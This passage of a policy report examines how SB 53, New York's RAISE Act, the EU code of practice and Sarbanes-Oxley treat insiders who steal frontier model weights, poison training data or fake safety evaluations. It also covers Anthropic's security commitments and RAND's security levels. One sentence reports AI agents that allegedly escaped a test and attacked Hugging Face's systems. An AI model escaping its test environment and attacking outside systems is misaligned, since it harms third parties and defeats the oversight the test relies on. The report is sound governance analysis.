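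SB 53's main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, counting their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

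"Transfer" covers what Sam did with his portable drive, and "modification" covers tampering with a stored checkpoint. Robin's case is harder. He corrupted the training data, but the lab had approved the run that produced the weights, so a court might not call the modification unauthorised. The Act also does not define "unreleased". The sensible reading is that weights stay unreleased while customers can reach the model only through the lab's servers. Otherwise the duty would lapse at launch, when the weights are still worth stealing.

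The Act sets no minimum standard. A lab could write that one manager approves exports of the weights, and it would comply by following that rule. If it promised two approvals and used one, it would be in breach, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one.

The ban on false statements matters more for safety records. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misdescribing how well they follow their own frameworks. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision.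 A faked hacking score could therefore fall under the ban.

The Act makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If Nina deceived the lab and it believed the score it published, the exception might protect it. But a court could ask whether it was reasonable to let one person run the test, choose the result and write the report, which would give labs a legal reason to separate those duties. Nina herself faces little risk under this part of the Act, because the penalties fall on the company.

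A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That may be true of interviews and blog posts, but it is less so of formal reports, because a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, and their results, with each new frontier model.

Incident reporting is the weakest part of the Act for insider theft. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A lab that finds a copy of its best model on a competitor's server therefore has no duty under the Act to tell the state until somebody has been hurt, which is too late for the report to serve as an early warning.

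### Who checks?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, and a two-month launch delay could easily cost more.

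An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the delay would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators then dropped the audit requirement, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends the law's general approach. It argues that AI changes so fast that a detailed rule may soon be wrong, so the law lets companies design their own practices, makes them disclose evidence, and lets the government check their claims. The report accepts that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. For insider controls, at least, the state still mostly takes companies at their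 word, and no state official routinely checks who has opened a lab's weights.

In November 2026, California's attorney general used older laws to sue OpenAI after AI agents escaped from a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. The caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

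The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The allegations remain unproven, and the case is not about dishonest staff. But if this one is true, a state that suspected an insider of faking a safety record might spend months getting the raw transcripts.

### New York and Europe

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the current version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) copies California's wording on weights and false statements almost exactly. Unlike California's law, it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, which makes vague descriptions riskier. Large developers must also file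 a statement with the state every two years, naming their main owners and contacts.

The other difference is the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to limit staff access to sensitive systems and have a top executive sign a yearly compliance statement, so it is familiar with separation of duties. No one has yet tested whether its new powers let it demand particular controls from AI labs.

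The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the most specific of the three. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and the code is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

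Companies that sign must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include insiders. They agree to run background checks on staff and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably get that access. They also agree to train people to recognise and report insider threats, check training data for signs of tampering, and keep a register of everywhere they store weights. The data checks are aimed at someone like Robin, whom SB 53 may miss. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims.

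The code also requires a separation of duties familiar from accounting. The executive who monitors how the company manages serious risks may not also run research or product development. This rule would not stop Victor, who is that executive's boss, but it would keep Nina's department from reporting to the person in charge of the launch.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against insiders | Describe your own approach | Describe it in detail | Background checks, training, data checks and a register of copies |
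| Reporting stolen weights | Within 15 days, if someone is hurt or killed | Within 72 hours, if someone is hurt or killed | Within 5 days for a serious breach, even if nobody is hurt |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

None of the three requires a second person to approve access to the weights.

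### Does Sarbanes-Oxley reach the weights?

Anthropic's sale of shares brings it under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In its registration statement of 26 October 2026, Anthropic said it had applied to list on Nasdaq. A company that sells shares this way must file the signed certificates described earlier with each quarterly and annual report.

The requirements to assess internal controls take effect later. Anthropic ticked the box for a "non-accelerated filer", which does not need an auditor's opinion on its controls. That exemption may be temporary, because every newly public company starts in this category and can leave it only after a year of public reporting and one annual report. Under the long-standing rules, a newly public company's first annual report also needs no assessment of controls by management. If a company goes public late in 2026 and its financial year ends in December, both the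 assessment and the auditor's opinion should first appear in its report on 2027, published in early 2028. Anthropic left the box for an "emerging growth company" blank, so it cannot claim the longer exemption, of up to five years, that smaller newcomers get.

Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, because the founders hold most of the ordinary vote. Controlled companies are exempt from some rules on independent directors, but they must still have an independent audit committee.

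Even in 2028, the auditor may never check who can copy the model. Section 404 concerns controls over financial reporting, which the rules define as a process for making sure that the accounts are reliable. This includes preventing or promptly detecting unauthorised use of the company's assets, but only where it could materially affect the financial statements. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, and much of what a lab spent on a model may never appear in its accounts as an asset, because companies generally have to record research spending as an expense straight away. The auditor will want to know who can change a customer's bill, but may not check who can change a safety score, because that has no obvious effect on the accounts.

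Controls over financial reporting overlap little with controls against the theft of trade secrets. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was subject to Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act throughout the year in which Linwei Ding copied Google's chip secrets. The theft did not make Alphabet's accounts wrong, so there was no reason for an audit of them to find it.

Publicly listed labs face some additional pressure. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which could force a lab to announce a theft that SB 53 lets it keep secret. Investors can also sue over a false statement that mattered to the share price, and a faked evaluation might affect that of a company that markets itself on safety.

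One part of Sarbanes-Oxley already applies to private companies and individuals. Section 802 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation. Prosecutors used it against Ahmad Abouammo, the former Twitter manager who gave the FBI a backdated invoice. Nina would probably not break this law by faking an internal test that no federal agency had asked about, but she might if she altered the transcripts after a federal investigation began.

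The closest existing equivalent to a Section 404 audit of the weights is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm tests a company's security controls. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had the "Type 2" version, in which the auditors test whether controls worked over a period of months, not just whether they existed on one day. But the company helps choose which systems the report covers, and normally shows it only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential.

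### Which insiders does Anthropic promise to stop?

The American laws hold labs to their own promises, so the wording of those promises matters. Anthropic's 2025 standard left out "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the standard.

In the same standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams". In November 2025 Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team could get nearly unlimited physical access to the machines and, if competent, could probably extract the weights. Two of the three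 companies have a motive, because they train leading models of their own or have a large stake in a lab that does.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that Anthropic's policy promised something the company was not doing, but he did not call the company reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied the standard everywhere its models run, with no exceptions for cloud providers. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said instead that the May change had put the threat outside the policy, because people at a cloud provider with authorised access are insiders too. He cited CISA's definition of an insider, which, like this report's, depends on access rather than employer.

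Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and thought Karnofsky's reading extended it to 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He said he had understood "sophisticated" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy referred to access to systems that process them. Habryka replied that if authorisation is the test, a data centre executive with no permission to open the weights is not an excluded insider, so the original promise applies to them.

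Another participant disputed that such an executive could steal anything. Amazon's Nitro servers give no employee a way into customers' data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. The TEE.fail attack, published shortly before, supports his general point, though it does not show that anyone could have taken Anthropic's weights from Amazon.

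Habryka has the stronger argument about the wording, because a reader would not guess that a promise to stop corporate espionage teams left out the best-placed ones. It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke the promise, because that depends on how well the data centres are secured against their owners, and nobody outside has the evidence.

Another commenter raised the more practical objection that if the exclusion covers a large share of technical staff, it also weakens the promise to stop criminal hackers, because they typically break in by taking over an insider's account. Two-party control reduces the risk from such a takeover.

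Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording, but also that including so much specific detail had probably been a mistake, because nobody can know in advance which measures will matter most. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and moved away from such detail. The new version relies more on published goals and regular risk reports than on fixed standards, and it separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Goals are easier to revise when the threat changes, but they are also harder to break, so an outsider or a state attorney general would find it harder to show that the company had failed to meet them.

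### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights offers a common scale for comparing companies. It defines five security levels, each based on the attackers that a company at that level should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Which insiders this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None in particular |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | None in particular |
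| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An employee with a grievance or a buyer |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the few most capable states | An employee whom such a state has placed, bribed or threatened as part of a large operation |

At the lower two levels, a lab mainly needs ordinary good practice, such as strong logins and prompt software updates, which does little against someone with authorised access. Measures aimed explicitly at insiders begin at the third level. RAND wanted labs to prioritise steps such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can reach them, and running a programme to detect insider threats. For the fifth and highest level, it suggested completely isolated networks, physical limits on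 outgoing data, and special hardware that holds the weights and lets only answers out. RAND judged that this level was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

By this measure, Anthropic's 2025 standard was uneven. It aimed to stop criminal groups and basic insiders, who belong to the third level, but did not cover the insiders best placed to take the weights.

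Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends security in line with the second level for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the third for models that greatly speed up AI research, and the fourth for models that could automate it. So even for a model that could help build a biological weapon, the framework may recommend only a level that RAND did not design to stop insiders. Google may well do more in practice, as its rules for ordinary software suggest. OpenAI's published commitments focus more on security practices than on which insiders those practices should stop. None of the three companies' documents show how hard it would be to steal from them.

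Protecting the ideas behind the models, the subject of RAND's July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, imposes more on researchers than protecting the weights does. A lab can restrict access to its weights without affecting most researchers, but to keep a training method secret, it has to control who talks to whom.

### Is ordinary good practice enough for now?

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Karnofsky made a similar argument about security. His main worry about 2025 models was individuals and small groups of terrorists, and security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers should contain that threat. Labs also have selfish reasons to vet the people who handle their most valuable files and to keep that group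 small. No theft of frontier weights is publicly known, and insiders caught stealing mostly took other things.

The argument is reasonable, but it may not hold as models become more capable. Karnofsky accepted that theft by a well-placed insider could then matter more. Five months after that exchange, Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability. Self-interest also protects the lab better than it protects the public, since the lab does not bear all the harm that a stolen model could do.

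### The case for state-grade security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed two months earlier, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that labs would soon need isolated data centres, intense vetting of staff and work inside secure government-style facilities. RAND's higher security levels include broadly similar measures. A lab cannot recover a stolen model, so it cannot wait for a theft to show that its security was too weak. Companies also cannot vet staff as thoroughly as governments can. A company can check an applicant's degree and criminal record, but it has no way to find out whether a foreign intelligence service has approached them or is threatening their parents.

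Government vetting has a poor record, however. Robert Hanssen and Edward Snowden both held security clearances. The NSA also believed it had completed reforms that its auditors found half finished. Isolation looks more dependable than vetting because it does not require anyone to judge a person's character, but it would have done little to stop a recorder hidden in a conference room.

### What would heavy controls cost?

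The plainest cost is time. Suppose new approvals take 15 minutes a day from each of 2,000 researchers. The lab loses 500 hours a day, the work of about 62 people. If each costs $1 million a year, the bill is $62 million. Controls are worth that to the lab if:

reduction in the yearly chance of theft × loss from a theft > yearly cost of the controls

If a theft would cost the lab $5 billion, the controls are justified if they cut the yearly chance of one by about 1.2 percentage points. If the public would lose another $45 billion, a cut of 0.12 points is enough. These figures are invented, but they show that the case for the controls depends mostly on the chance of a theft and the harm it would do. A lab could easily measure only the time lost to the controls.

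Fairness is harder to quantify. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that slightly more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China than from the United States. A rule barring foreign staff from sensitive work would exclude many of the people who do it. US law also generally prohibits employers from choosing staff by national origin, with a narrow exception for jobs that need a security clearance.

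In 2018 the US Department of Justice began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to cases against academics, several of which collapsed. The department ended the programme in 2022, saying that the programme had created a perception of bias, though the department had found no bias in the cases themselves. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around that time, and 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers. Those who answered may have been more worried than those who did not. Still, a lab that treats a nationality as a warning sign risks losing tips from the colleagues best placed to notice a foreign approach.

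Secrecy can also hide danger, and letting outside evaluators in is a better remedy than weakening security. One participant in the LessWrong thread suggested that weak security might be useful, because a company would hesitate to spend $100 billion on a model that its competitors could steal, and because a stolen copy would let others check whether the model threatened them. The commenter rightly called this a terrible substitute for auditing, and it would also give the model to the most capable thieves.

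### What evidence would settle it?

A lab can reduce much of the disagreement by applying its strictest controls to the fewest people. Thorough vetting and constant logging would cost little for the 50 to 100 people whom Habryka expected to have access, and the lab could tell them what the job involves before they accept it. The remaining dispute is mainly about the thousands of others who know something about how the lab trains its models or who work for the companies that host them.

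A lab could test whether good corporate practice is enough against lone employees by giving hired experts an ordinary engineer's account and a month to get a decoy weights file out of the building. If they usually succeeded, that practice would look inadequate, however good the written policy. The case for state-grade security depends more on how often foreign governments approach staff, which labs could estimate by asking employees to report approaches and sharing the totals. It also depends on how soon competitors catch up on their own, because a model that others can match in a few months is worth less to a thief.

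A lab could measure the downsides of controls by introducing them in some teams a few months before others and comparing how much work gets done, who resigns and whether foreign staff leave at a higher rate.
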